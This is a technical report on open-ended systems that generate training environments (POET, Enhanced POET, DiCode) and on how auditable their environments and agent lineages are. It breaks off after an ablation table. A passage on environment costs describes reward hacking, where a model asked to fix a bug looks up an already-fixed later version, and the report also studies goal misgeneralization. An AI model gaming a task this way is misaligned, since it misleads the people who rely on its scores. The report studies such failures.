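# Readable Environment Programs in Open-Ended Training Systems, from POET to OMNI-EPIC and After

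## Generated training environments and what it means to inspect one

An open-ended training system is a computer program that keeps inventing simulated worlds and trains software agents in them. In most machine learning, people pick a problem, such as labeling photographs or playing Go, and researchers improve their algorithms until one of them solves it. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) proposed a single algorithm that both poses the challenges and learns to meet them. An open-ended algorithm like this has no fixed final goal and is meant to keep producing new challenges that its agents can still learn from. Understanding how one of these agents came to behave as it does starts with the worlds it trained in, and what a person can find out about those worlds depends a good deal on the form in which the system stored them.

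### A ten-square world

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The agent, usually a neural network, chooses actions. The environment is the simulated world in which it acts, with its rules, its reward and its conditions for ending an attempt; one attempt from start to finish is an episode. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe a standard way of programming this. A function named `reset` puts the world into an initial state. A function named `step` carries out one action, and nothing else moves the simulation forward. In Gymnasium `step` also returns the reward. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, have a language model write environments in which the reward and the end of the episode get functions of their own, `reward` and `terminated`. With that division a whole environment fits into a few lines of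 Python:

```python
import random

def reset(seed):
    start = random.Random(seed).randint(0, 4)
    return {"agent": start, "coin": 9}

def step(state, action):              # -1 is left, +1 is right
    square = min(9, max(0, state["agent"] + action))
    return {"agent": square, "coin": state["coin"]}

def reward(state):
    return 10 if state["agent"] == state["coin"] else 0

def terminated(state):
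    return state["agent"] == state["coin"]
```

The world is a corridor of ten squares, numbered 0 to 9. `reset` places the agent on one of the first five squares and a coin on the last. The agent sees both positions and moves one square at a time. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, and every other move earns nothing.

An agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the network so that the agent earns a higher return. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at time t and γ is a discount factor below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, an agent that starts on square 4 and walks straight to the coin collects its 10 points on the fifth move, for a return of 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. A single step in the wrong direction adds two moves and lowers the return to about 5.3. Training therefore changes the agent's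 behavior from wandering to walking right.

The argument of `reset` is a random seed. A computer generates "random" numbers from a formula, and the seed is the formula's starting number, so `reset(7)` puts the agent on the same square every time. In this corridor, only the starting square is random. If the floor were slippery, every move would need a random draw too. Some libraries make that explicit. In *Jaxnasium* (2026), the `step` function takes a random key along with the state and the action.

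An agent that only ever walks left would never finish, so a time limit cuts the episode off. Towers and colleagues distinguish this cutoff (truncation) from a real ending (termination), and they use a car race to show how the difference affects what an agent learns. A car that is about to crash just past the finish line loses no reward if the episode terminates after the last lap. But if a time limit interrupts the race, the training algorithm also estimates the rewards that would have followed, so the agent learns to drive as though the race went on.

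### Why systems generate environments

A person can easily write that corridor by hand, but useful environments cost more. For an early 2026 newsletter post from the research organization Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use environments for training language models. One task usually cost $200 to $2,000, and one interviewee put a good replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. A model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes, and a lab might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

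Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a robot that has to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. A developer may not foresee every awkward way the objects can lie and stack, and even one who did would need a long time to specify them all. Dennis and colleagues propose that the developer instead write an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the blocks in a maze, and let an algorithm set them. Later pipelines automate much more of the work. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes one that produced 1,000 environments in code, each with a database behind it, and *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large language model of that name, describes another that built more than 10,000 from real software projects in nine programming languages.

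Environments that people design by hand go wrong too. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code in which somebody has already fixed it. Builders find such flaws by going over the same environment many times. With 10,000 environments, a person can realistically check only a sample, and in the GLM-5 pipeline a language model writes even the functions that interpret the test results. People instead decide what the generator may vary and which of its environments the system keeps.

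The choice of which worlds to keep can matter more than any single world, as Dennis and colleagues found with mazes. When they placed the blocks at random, the mazes seldom had substantial walls. An adversary that placed the blocks to minimize the agent's reward built mazes with unreachable goals. Their own method, PAIRED, adds a second agent and scores the generator by how far that agent outperforms the one in training. An impossible maze scores zero because both agents fail in it, so the scoring favors mazes that are hard but solvable. The score estimates regret, the gap between the return an agent gets and the best return possible in that world. All three methods use the same maze program, so a reader who had only that program would not know which kind of maze the agent had encountered. In *SPADE* (2026), the generator is itself a model in training, which writes whole environments in Python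 and learns from a version of regret.

### What the system stores

POET builds each obstacle course from a short list of numbers, such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps. This list is its encoding, the stored description from which a system builds an environment. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) introduced a successor that uses small neural networks to shape the terrain. People wrote the walking simulator on which every course runs. Only later systems, including OMNI-EPIC, generate an environment program, which is executable code that defines the starting state, the rules, the reward and the end conditions. In the corridor example, POET's approach would leave the four functions alone and store two numbers, say the corridor's length and the coin's square, while OMNI-EPIC's would write new functions.

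Some worlds have no written rules. A neural world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next from past observations and actions. This report later discusses one example, Google DeepMind's Genie 3, whose worlds exist only as generated frames. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes symbolic from neural environments by how they produce the next state. A symbolic environment computes it by running code, while a neural one passes the present state and action through learned parameters. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), code gives deterministic execution and verifiable rewards, but only in domains that can be specified as a program. A learned simulator gives up determinism to cover things like search engines.

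Open-ended systems usually keep an archive of the environments they have made, which they use to judge whether a candidate is new and to build further environments. Environments and agents have separate lineages, which can differ. Suppose a system lengthens the ten-square corridor, A, to twenty squares to make corridor B. B's environment lineage, the record of which earlier environments the system made it from, is A. Now suppose an agent trains in A, a copy of it improves by training further in B, and the system copies the improved agent back into A to replace the weaker one. This copying is called transfer. The agent lineage, the record of which environments and earlier agents shaped an agent's parameters, now runs from A through B and back to A. The environment lineage alone doesn't show that the agent in A trained in B.

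### Reading a world, re-running it, and foreseeing what it teaches

People who call an environment inspectable may mean that someone can read its rules, that the same world can be rerun exactly, or that someone can predict what an agent will learn in it.

An environment that can be re-run exactly is not always easy to understand by reading it, and a readable one may be hard to re-run. A list of numbers and a seed can rebuild an obstacle course exactly, but a reader learns rather little from them. A task on a live website may come with clear instructions, but the site will have changed by next week. Repeating an environment exactly requires the encoding, the seed and the same version of the simulator, so Gymnasium's convention is to raise an environment's version number whenever a change alters its behavior. Even an exact copy of the environment is not enough to repeat the training. *Auditability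 Is Not One Property* (2026) points out that results in deep reinforcement learning can vary substantially with the random seeds and the evaluation protocol, and therefore reports the seeds and the uncertainty separately.

The corridor passes both tests. Anyone with a little Python can read it, and the seed fixes every episode for a given sequence of moves. But when the coin is on square 9, the policies "go to the coin" and "go right" choose the same move everywhere and earn the same return, so the reward doesn't favor either one during training. If the coin is instead on square 2 and the agent starts on square 4, the coin-seeker turns left and collects the coin's points, while the other policy walks to the far wall and stays there until time runs out.

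*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level like this non-distinguishing, meaning that every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal (go right) is also optimal for the true goal (get the coin). Training on such levels cannot penalize a policy that is optimal for the proxy. The paper also proves that adding a few distinguishing levels may not help. If one corridor in a hundred had the coin on the agent's left, a policy of going right would lose at most a hundredth of the maximum return, and a training run that stops within that margin of the best possible score could end with either that policy or one that gets the coin.

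Agents can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is easy to read. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels, and kept the coin at the right-hand end of every level. The reward was 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A reader could not have learned from the maze program that the agent would favor color over shape.

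It is also hard to predict how much variety is enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment, and spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level produced agents that found coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues tried something similar with cheese in the corner of a maze, and their agent kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

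Reading the code still helps, because a person who looks at `reset` can see that the coin never leaves square 9, suspect the ambiguity, change that number and watch what a trained agent does. But the reader has to think of the rival goal first, and only the experiment shows which goal the agent learned. A generator that favors high-regret levels can do some of this search without anyone suggesting the rival goal, since an agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin has moved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that such generators made agents more robust than random generation did, though some still learned the wrong goal. The generator must also be able to produce levels where the coin has moved. In the corridor, the seed changes only the agent's starting square, so a search through every seed would never move the coin.

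### Five questions for each system

Training is auditable if someone outside the process can use the records to establish and verify what an agent trained on. For a system that generates its own environments, this depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Can a person read the rules? These are the starting state and whatever `step` does, including any physics engine it calls.
2. Can a person read the reward? The question needs separate treatment because one world can carry opposite tasks: Faldor and colleagues mention a ball and a moving target, where the reward may be for hitting the target or for keeping clear of it. Many systems also have a success check, code or a model that decides whether the agent did the task, apart from the reward it trains on. Where a language model does the judging, a person can read its instructions but cannot read off its verdicts in advance.
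3. Can someone run the same world again?
4. Did the system record what it made the world from, and why it admitted it? The mazes of Dennis and colleagues are the reason for the second half: the rule for choosing worlds shapes the training as much as the code of any one of them.
5. Did the system record which agent trained there? *Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for a single episode, with the task, the environment, the agent's actions, the timing and any failures. An agent lineage has to link a great many episodes, and every transfer between worlds besides. Without one, even a complete and readable archive leaves open which of its worlds had any part in making a given agent.

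## POET and Enhanced POET: obstacle courses stored as numbers and small networks

In POET, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk from the left end of an obstacle course to the right end without falling over. Wang and colleagues adapted its two-dimensional world, seen from the side, from an existing task called Bipedal Walker Hardcore. Each leg has a motor at the hip and another at the knee. A neural network turns 24 inputs into commands for the four motors. Ten of the inputs are rangefinder measurements of the terrain, and the other 14 describe the robot's posture and movement. The network has two hidden layers of 40 units each and 2,720 connection weights. Nobody can tell how the robot walks by reading these weights, so a person who wants to know why it walks as it does has to watch it and then look into its training.

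### Eight numbers and a seed

POET describes a course with eight numbers. Six are lower and upper limits for the height of stumps, the width of gaps and the height of steps in a staircase. The other two are the number of steps and the roughness of the ground. The first course is flat. An obstacle gets a small starting value the first time POET mutates it, and each later mutation adds or subtracts a set amount, or a random amount for roughness.

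| Feature | Starting value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Gap width | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Step height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10.0 |

The simulator picks the size of each stump or gap at random between the two limits, using a seed that Wang and colleagues store with the course. A person who reads "gap width 4.0 to 6.0, roughness 0.3, no stumps" knows that the course has wide gaps in fairly smooth ground, but has to run the simulator to see where the gaps are.

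The reward is the same on every course. At each time step the robot earns

130 × Δx − 5 × Δ(hull angle) − 0.00035 × (applied torque)

where Δx is the distance it moved forward, the hull is its body and torque is the effort of its motors. If it falls, it gets −100 for that step and the episode ends. The episode also ends when the robot completes the course or when 2,000 time steps have passed. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the robot reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. They leave the idea of generating a separate reward for each course to future work.

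### One round of the loop

POET starts with one flat course and one agent with random weights. It then keeps a population of courses, each paired with its own agent, and repeatedly makes new courses, trains every agent on its own course, and tries agents out on each other's courses.

POET picks parents at random from the courses whose agents score at least 200, which is slightly below the score for a solved course and generally means that the agent can reach the end. It makes 512 children from these parents. Each child has its parent's numbers with one or more changed, a new seed, and a copy of the parent's agent. POET runs that agent on the new course and discards the course if the score is below 50, because it is probably too hard to learn from, or above 300, because it is too easy.

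The researchers, who worked at Uber, traced part of this design to minimal criterion coevolution, an earlier algorithm that evolved problems together with their solvers. In its maze experiment, the algorithm kept a new maze only if an existing agent could already solve it. It would therefore delete a maze that an agent could have learned to solve with a little practice. POET's lower limit of 50 allows obstacle courses that agents cannot yet complete but could soon learn.

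Wang and colleagues describe the next step in two ways. In the section on the encoding, if too many children pass the filter, POET admits those with the lowest scores. In the supplement's pseudocode, it ranks them by novelty and admits the most novel first. A child's novelty is the average distance between its numbers and those of the five most similar courses POET has admitted so far, including retired ones. The two rules can admit different courses, so anyone who wants to know why a particular course entered a run would have to check the code.

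Before a child enters the population, POET also tests the other agents on it, pairs the child with the best one, and applies the 50-to-300 filter again in case the course is too easy for that agent. The population in the main experiments holds 20 courses. When it is full, POET removes the oldest course and its agent to make room, but keeps the course's numbers in the archive.

For training, POET uses evolution strategies, a method that learns by trying small random changes. It makes 512 noisy copies of the agent's weights, runs each copy on the course, and moves the weights toward the changes that scored well. If θ stands for the weights, εᵢ for the noise added to copy i, Eᵢ for that copy's score, σ for the size of the noise, n for the number of copies and α for the learning rate, one step is

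θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Eᵢεᵢ

In practice POET replaces the raw scores with ranks, which makes the step less sensitive to a few extreme results.

The third operation is transfer. For each course, POET tests the agents from all the other courses, both as they are and after one training step on that course. If the best candidate beats the course's current agent, POET replaces that agent with a copy of the candidate.

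### Reading a course's history from its numbers

Because mutations change a course's numbers in fixed steps, those numbers show the minimum number of generations POET needed to reach it. Suppose a course's widest gaps measure 6.0. The first mutation of the gap width set the range to 0.0 to 0.8. Each later mutation could raise the upper limit by at most 0.4, and (6.0 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 13, so the course needed at least 13 further mutations. A child receives at most one such change from its parent, so the course is at least 14 generations away from flat ground. Any mutation that narrowed the gaps along the way would have added two more generations, one for the narrowing and one to reverse it.

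A course also can't have offspring until its agent scores 200, so at each earlier stage some agent must already have been able to get to about the end of the course. This implies that POET reached the 6.0 gap through a series of narrower gaps that its agents could mostly handle.

Wang and colleagues call a course extremely challenging if its stumps reach 2.4, its gaps reach 6.0 and its roughness is at least 4.5. These are 1.2, 2.0 and 4.5 times the values in the original Bipedal Walker Hardcore task. Reaching them takes at least 11 mutations for the stumps, 14 for the gaps and eight for the roughness. One child can change several features at once, so every such course has at least 14 generations behind it. POET took about 2,200 iterations on average to solve one of these courses after it appeared, compared with about 640 for a course that met only one of the three conditions.

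The numbers give only a minimum. A reader needs a record of which course came from which to find the true sequence. The 2019 runs evidently kept one, because Wang and colleagues used each course's direct line of ancestors to calculate how much training POET had devoted to it. But even a complete list of ancestors covers only the courses, and the agent that crossed the gap may have learned to jump while training on a course outside that list.

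### The walker that learned to stand up

An example in the 2019 paper shows how much difference transferring agents between courses can make. On a flat course, an agent had learned to move forward without fully standing up, which worked well enough on level ground. At iteration 400, POET created a child course with small stumps and started its agent as a copy of the crouching one. The copy could move forward but often stumbled over the stumps, until several hundred more iterations of training taught it to stand up and jump over them. At iteration 1,175, POET tried this agent on the original flat course, where it beat the crouching agent and replaced it. With further training there, it became faster and more efficient.

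Wang and colleagues switched transfer off and trained the crouching agent on the flat course for 3,000 iterations to see whether it would have stood up anyway. It changed little and reached a score of 309, while the upright gait reached 349 with the same amount of training. If both walkers finish the course, they earn the same amount for distance, so the 40-point difference must come from the penalties for tilting and motor effort.

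Only the record of transfers shows where the upright walker on the flat course learned to stand. The agent's weights went from the flat course to the one with stumps at iteration 400 and came back at iteration 1,175. The flat course's encoding contains no stumps, gaps or steps, and the course has no ancestors because it was the first in the run. The reward formula favors moving forward with little effort, which is compatible with either way of walking. Both scores are well above 230, so the test for a solved course doesn't distinguish them.

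### Thousands of replacements

Transfers like this one are common in POET. For each of three long runs, Wang and colleagues counted how often a group of incoming agents was tested on a course and how often one of them replaced the course's current agent.

| Run | Replacement attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,894 | 53.62% |
| 2 | 19,014 | 49.26% |
| 3 | 18,798 | 48.89% |

This works out to between about 9,200 and 10,100 replacements per run. The population held up to 20 courses and a run lasted 25,200 iterations, so a copy from another course replaced the agent on a typical course about once every 50 iterations.

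The family tree of the courses therefore differs from that of the agents. Each course has one parent, which never changes. An agent also has only one ancestor at any earlier moment, because POET copies agents whole and never blends two of them. But that ancestor may have been training on a course in a distant branch of the tree, and its own ancestor on yet another. If the agents' paths were drawn on the family tree of courses, they would cross between branches and double back, as the crouching walker's did. An agent may also train on a course for a thousand iterations and be replaced before any other course has taken a copy, in which case none of that training survives in any agent.

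Many of the replacements may have been mistakes. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's score varies by chance and that a candidate had to beat the incumbent only once. They then required a candidate to beat the highest of the incumbent's last five scores, both before and after a training step. The share of successful attempts fell from about 50% to about 22%, and they take the earlier figure as a sign of many false positives. Under the stricter rule, POET still produced and solved courses of the same difficulty and variety, with roughly 80% of the computation.

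For someone tracing an agent's training, a false positive matters as much as any other transfer, because the new weights came from another course whether or not they were better. But an entry in the transfer record is not by itself evidence that the agent gained a skill at that point. Wang and colleagues could say that the transfer mattered for the crouching walker because they had run the same agent without it.

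### What other training methods did on the same courses

Wang and colleagues tested how much an agent's history matters by checking whether new agents could learn hard courses simply by practicing on them. They took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents directly on each with the same learning method, making five attempts per course of up to 16,000 training steps each. POET had scored over 230 on all five courses, while the new agents' best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on a staircase with very large steps, and 19.2 on a mixture of gaps and stumps.

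The agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop. One slowly lowered a foot to the bottom of a gap and balanced there until time ran out. Someone who had read the reward formula could have predicted this, since an agent that stands still keeps its points and one that jumps and falls gets −100. But it would have been hard to predict from the formula alone which agents would stop and which would get across, because POET's agents trained on the same reward.

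A second comparison trained the new agents on gradually harder courses. Each agent began on flat ground and moved to the next course whenever it scored 200. From one course to the next, each obstacle either stayed the same or grew by one mutation step, until the course matched one of POET's. The agents received as many training steps as POET had used. They often succeeded on courses that met one of the three conditions for difficulty but fell well short on those that met two or three.

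Both comparisons favor POET in one respect, because it had generated and solved all the target courses itself. They give little evidence of how POET would do on a course that somebody else chose, and Wang and colleagues accept that it can't guarantee reaching one. The gradual training also followed an invented sequence rather than the actual ancestors of each course, so it didn't test whether a person with the full list of ancestors could use it to train a similar agent.

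In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with all transfers switched off. A new course still received a copy of its parent's agent, but agents never moved between existing courses, so a single family tree could show the history of both courses and agents. None of these runs solved any extremely challenging courses, so POET needed transfers to reach its hardest courses.

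### Terrain from a small network

POET describes each course with eight numbers, so however long it runs, it produces only stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground in different sizes. *Enhanced POET*, which Wang and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in July 2020, replaces the numbers with a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. This small neural network takes a horizontal position x and outputs the height of the ground there. The simulator runs the network at one position after another and joins the heights into a landscape.

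The networks start out very simple. One with no hidden units might compute

height = 0.3x

which is a steady slope. Mutations can change a weight or add and remove units and connections, and the units can apply functions such as a sine, a square or a sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve. If a mutation adds a sine unit to the slope, the network might become

height = 0.3x + 1.5 sin(2x)

and the ground now rises and falls in regular waves as it climbs. This formula is invented, and a reader with some school mathematics can still picture the result. After many mutations a network may feed sines into squares and the squares into sigmoids, and then hardly anyone could.

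Small changes are also harder to interpret in Enhanced POET. When the original POET added 0.4 to the gap width, the gaps got wider and the stumps stayed the same. In the formula above, changing the 2 to a 3 moves every hill and valley on the course. Comparing a parent's weights with its child's shows everything that changed, but a person would have to draw both landscapes to see how the change would affect a robot.

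The courses are easy to draw, however, because the same weights always give the same heights. *Enhanced POET* includes many such pictures, which show jagged slopes, sudden drops and irregular surfaces that the eight numbers could not describe. In one way a picture is more informative than the old list of numbers, which gave only the range of the obstacles until someone rebuilt the course from its seed. The physics and the reward formula did not change, so they are as readable as before.

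Storing courses as networks makes them harder to search and compare. In the original POET, a person could find every course with gaps wider than 6.0 by checking one number per course. In Enhanced POET, the same search requires generating every landscape and writing a program to recognize gaps. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparisons with other training methods, they could no longer sort courses by stump height, gap width and roughness. Instead, they grouped the courses by whether POET had solved them early, midway or late in the run, and from each group they chose the course whose agent had the lowest initial score on it.

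This gave them 15 courses from five runs. They trained new agents on each course with evolution strategies and with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning method. With each method, they tried training directly on the full course and also starting on flat ground, then raising the hills in steps of 2% of their final height. In 300 training runs, the new agents solved the early courses, did much worse on the middle ones and failed on the late ones.

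Each of these agents received as much simulated experience as POET had spent on the course's direct ancestors, including tests of incoming agents on those courses. As Wang and colleagues describe it, this total excludes any training an incoming agent had already received on another branch. If so, POET's agents had more experience than the agents they were compared with, because the total followed the courses' ancestry instead of the agents' own training histories. This makes the comparison less even than it looks, but it would not explain why a method stops making progress at an obstacle.

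### Novelty by ranking agents

POET's way of measuring novelty also no longer worked with the new encoding. Lists of eight numbers are easy to compare, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two networks, which may produce almost the same landscape even when their structures differ. Enhanced POET instead compares courses by how a set of agents performs on them. If the agents rank in a different order on a new course than on existing ones, the new course probably requires different skills.

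The calculation has three steps. POET first runs every agent, active or archived, on the course. It then clips the scores to a minimum and a maximum, since it isn't useful to know how badly an agent failed or how far it exceeded what was needed. Finally, it replaces the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best.

The following example uses five agents, invented scores, and limits of 50 and 300. Agent A5 walks with one leg raised, a case that Wang and colleagues also use. This gait wastes energy on flat ground but helps the agent step over stumps.

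| Agent | Score on flat ground | Rank value | Score on stumps | Rank value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 310, limited to 300 | 0.5 | 180 | 0.25 |
| A2 | 280 | 0.25 | 150 | 0 |
| A3 | 240 | 0 | 100 | −0.25 |
| A4 | 190 | −0.25 | 70 | −0.5 |
| A5 | 130 | −0.5 | 240 | 0.5 |

The distance between the two courses is the straight-line distance between their columns of rank values. A1 to A4 each drop by 0.25 and A5 rises by 1, so the distance is √(4 × 0.25² + 1²), or about 1.12. On a third course with gentle hills, each agent might score 20 points less than on flat ground. The agents would still rank in the same order, so the distance between the hilly and flat courses would be zero, even though the landscapes look different. A course's novelty is its average distance to its five nearest neighbors, as before.

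This measure works for any kind of environment because it uses only scores. However, on the old courses, where both measures could be used, POET needed about 82% more training steps with the ranking-based measure than with the original to reach the same variety and difficulty.

The ranking also makes POET's decisions harder to check afterwards. In the original version, a person with the list of past encodings could recalculate how novel a course was when it appeared. With the ranking, they would need the weights of every agent active or archived at the time, and would have to rerun them all on the course. Pictures of the landscapes wouldn't help much, since a course may look new and still have a novelty close to zero.

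### A family tree of 100 courses

Wang and colleagues published a family tree of the first 100 courses from one Enhanced POET run. Each course is a small picture of its landscape, with lines leading down to its children. The shape around the picture distinguishes active courses from archived ones, and a darker border marks a later course. The tree has several large branches that split into smaller ones. Wang and colleagues contrast this with earlier attempts to simulate open-ended evolution, which usually produced one long trunk because a single successful type replaced all the others.

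This figure shows the complete ancestry of 100 courses, so a reader can trace how the terrain became more complicated, which a list of network weights would not allow. Red arrows mark successful transfers. Most connect courses that are close together in the tree, and a few cross from one side to the other. But the arrows cover only one round of transfers, between the arrival of the 100th course and the 101st. Enhanced POET tries transfers every 25 iterations, so a full run of 60,000 iterations has about 2,400 rounds.

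An agent can lose the ability to cross a course it once solved, so a reader could not work out what it can do now even from the complete set of arrows. Wang and colleagues took the first 80 courses that one run had created and solved, and tested each course's agent on all 80. Every agent could solve its own course, but none could solve most of the others. Agents from later in the run had limited success even on earlier courses, which were generally easier.

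Whether a person could reconstruct the agents' full history depends on what the software saved. The code for both versions is public. Its instructions cover how to start a run and how to copy the training logs from a computing cluster, but they don't list what the logs contain, so someone looking for the transfers would have to check the code or the logs from a run. *CHILD POET*, by the programmer eirikolberg, is a modified version of the code that needs less computing power and includes a short glossary. According to the glossary, the configuration stored under a course's name does not include its pattern-producing network, which belongs to a separate set of parameters. If the original code is organized the same way, a person who saved only the configurations could not redraw the terrain.

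### How long the courses keep coming

The more flexible encoding was meant to let POET keep producing new courses for longer. To measure whether it did, Wang and colleagues proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. To count, a course must be neither too easy nor too hard, when it first appears, for the agents the run has produced so far, including archived ones. A course that a much earlier agent can already cross comfortably doesn't count. POET must also eventually solve the course, which excludes impossible ones.

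Wang and colleagues compared five runs of each version. The two counts rose at about the same rate until around 20,000 iterations, when the original POET leveled off. Enhanced POET kept rising almost linearly until the experiment ended, slowing slightly after about 30,000 iterations. They attribute the slowdown to the courses getting harder, so that agents take longer to reach the score required for a course to produce offspring. They did not publish the data behind that explanation.

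Enhanced POET attributes the original version's plateau to its encoding, which had run out of new combinations of stumps, gaps and rough ground. This is plausible, but the two versions also differed in how they measured novelty and handled transfers. The comparison doesn't include runs that combine the new algorithm with the old eight-number encoding, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the encoding.

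Wang and colleagues expect Enhanced POET to eventually run out of new courses too, because this robot can physically cross only so many shapes of ground. A pattern-producing network can generate any hill, but it can't add a door, a second robot or a different goal. Such changes need a generator that writes the environment program itself.

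## Dreaming in Code: a training history published level by level

In OMNI-EPIC, a language model invents tasks for a simulated robot and writes each one as a Python program, and the system trains a specialist agent for each task. Maxence Faldor and Antoine Cully of Imperial College London, who co-wrote the OMNI-EPIC paper, later used generated code to train a single agent for a single game. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) describes the method, called DiCode. A language model writes practice levels, and the agent trains on them alongside the full game. The researchers have put the levels from five runs online, where anyone can go through them one at a time.

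### Levels of a fixed game

The game is Craftax. The player gathers wood, stone, coal and iron, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps, fights monsters and climbs down through nine floors. The player earns between 1 and 8 points for each of 67 achievements, for a maximum of 226 points. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and iron armor takes three iron and three coal.

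A DiCode level is a Python class with three parts. One builds the starting world, including the agent's inventory. Another sets up to 12 numbers, such as how often monsters appear and how much damage they do. The last lists the achievements the agent has to complete. The game engine underneath never changes, although Mitsides and colleagues describe this as code that redefines the rules of the game. They tell the model that it can adjust the damage a zombie does but can't make zombies fly. Once a reader has studied the engine, each level is therefore mostly a page of settings. This puts DiCode somewhere between POET's eight numbers and a program that defines a world from scratch.

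Each level builds a new random layout for every episode, so repeating one attempt exactly also takes that episode's random key.

The level's code does not contain the reward. The agent earns the usual Craftax points, except for achievements that its starting state already satisfies. It also gets a bonus for completing the level's goal:

bonus = max(d, 2 × R)

Here d is a fixed minimum and R is the agent's average return on the full game in the previous training cycle. An agent that averages 40 points on the full game gets a bonus of 80, as long as d is below 80. The bonus for the same level therefore grows as the agent improves, and calculating it requires the agent's average return from the previous cycle. Mitsides and colleagues added the bonus because an agent would otherwise collect the easy early points and ignore the level's purpose.

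### Choosing which level to build on

DiCode makes each new level by modifying a parent level, which it chooses using a score called learnability. If the agent currently succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a level, the level's learnability is

p × (1 − p)

This is zero for a level that the agent always fails or always completes. It is highest, at 0.25, for a level that the agent completes half the time.

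A level can become a parent only if the agent succeeds on it at least 50% of the time and on each of its existing children less than 25% of the time. DiCode picks among the eligible levels in proportion to their learnability, which is the agent's success rate multiplied by its failure rate. Suppose the agent's success rates on three eligible levels are 50%, 80% and 95%. Their learnability scores are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.0475, so DiCode picks them with probabilities of about 55%, 35% and 10%.

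The condition about children keeps the search from following one successful branch. Once the agent succeeds at a child level a quarter of the time, DiCode stops generating children from that level's parent. The child can become a parent itself when the agent's success rate on it reaches 50%. If all of a parent's children are too hard, the parent stays eligible and the model can try generating a different child.

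Learnability doesn't separate skill from luck. If completing a level depended on a coin flip, the agent would succeed half the time forever and the level would keep the highest possible learnability score. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest also measuring whether the success rate is changing.

### From a description to a level

The language model, Qwen3-235B, has public weights and writes each level in two steps. In the first, it receives the rules of Craftax in plain language, the parent's description, and the agent's success rates on the parent and on the full game. It then writes a justification for the next level, followed by a detailed description. In the second, it receives this description, the source code of the game's main components, and a few example levels, and turns the description into Python. The second prompt does not include the justification.

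DiCode then runs the agent briefly in the new level and discards the level if the code fails. This tests whether the code runs, but not whether the level matches its description. About 60% of candidates pass. The system requests 12 candidates at a time to get ten levels, ends up with about seven on average, and fills the remaining places with older levels.

The agent plays 1,024 copies of the game in parallel, and 20% of them always run the full game. In every second iteration, 53% of the copies run up to ten new levels and 27% run older levels from the archive. In the other iterations, the remaining 80% run 15 levels from the archive. DiCode favors archived levels with high learnability and those the agent has not trained on for a long time.

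### Results on the full game

Mitsides and colleagues trained agents with DiCode and four other methods for two billion game steps, using eight random seeds per method. They then tested the agents on 1,024 Craftax worlds that none of them had trained on. DiCode's agents averaged 48.55 points, about 17% more than the 41.59 for the best other method. Their alternative project page gives 16% and slightly lower success rates, but the conference paper has the later figures.

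The difference was larger for achievements that come later in the game.

| Achievement | DiCode | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron armor | 47% | 15% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines (floor 2) | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

The strongest alternative was ordinary reinforcement learning on a new random world in each episode. The other three methods chose among random seeds, which change the terrain but can't give the agent a better pickaxe or start it on a lower floor. DiCode's agent did better than all four while spending only a fifth of its practice on the full game.

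Every method in the comparison got the same number of game steps, but in a timing test on matched hardware, a DiCode run took about 32 hours and ordinary training took nine. Almost half of DiCode's time went into recompiling the simulator for new levels. The results don't show how the other methods would have done with 32 hours.

To find out which parts of DiCode mattered, Mitsides and colleagues changed one part at a time and ran each variant with five seeds.

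| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80B) | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model (30B) | 44.38 |
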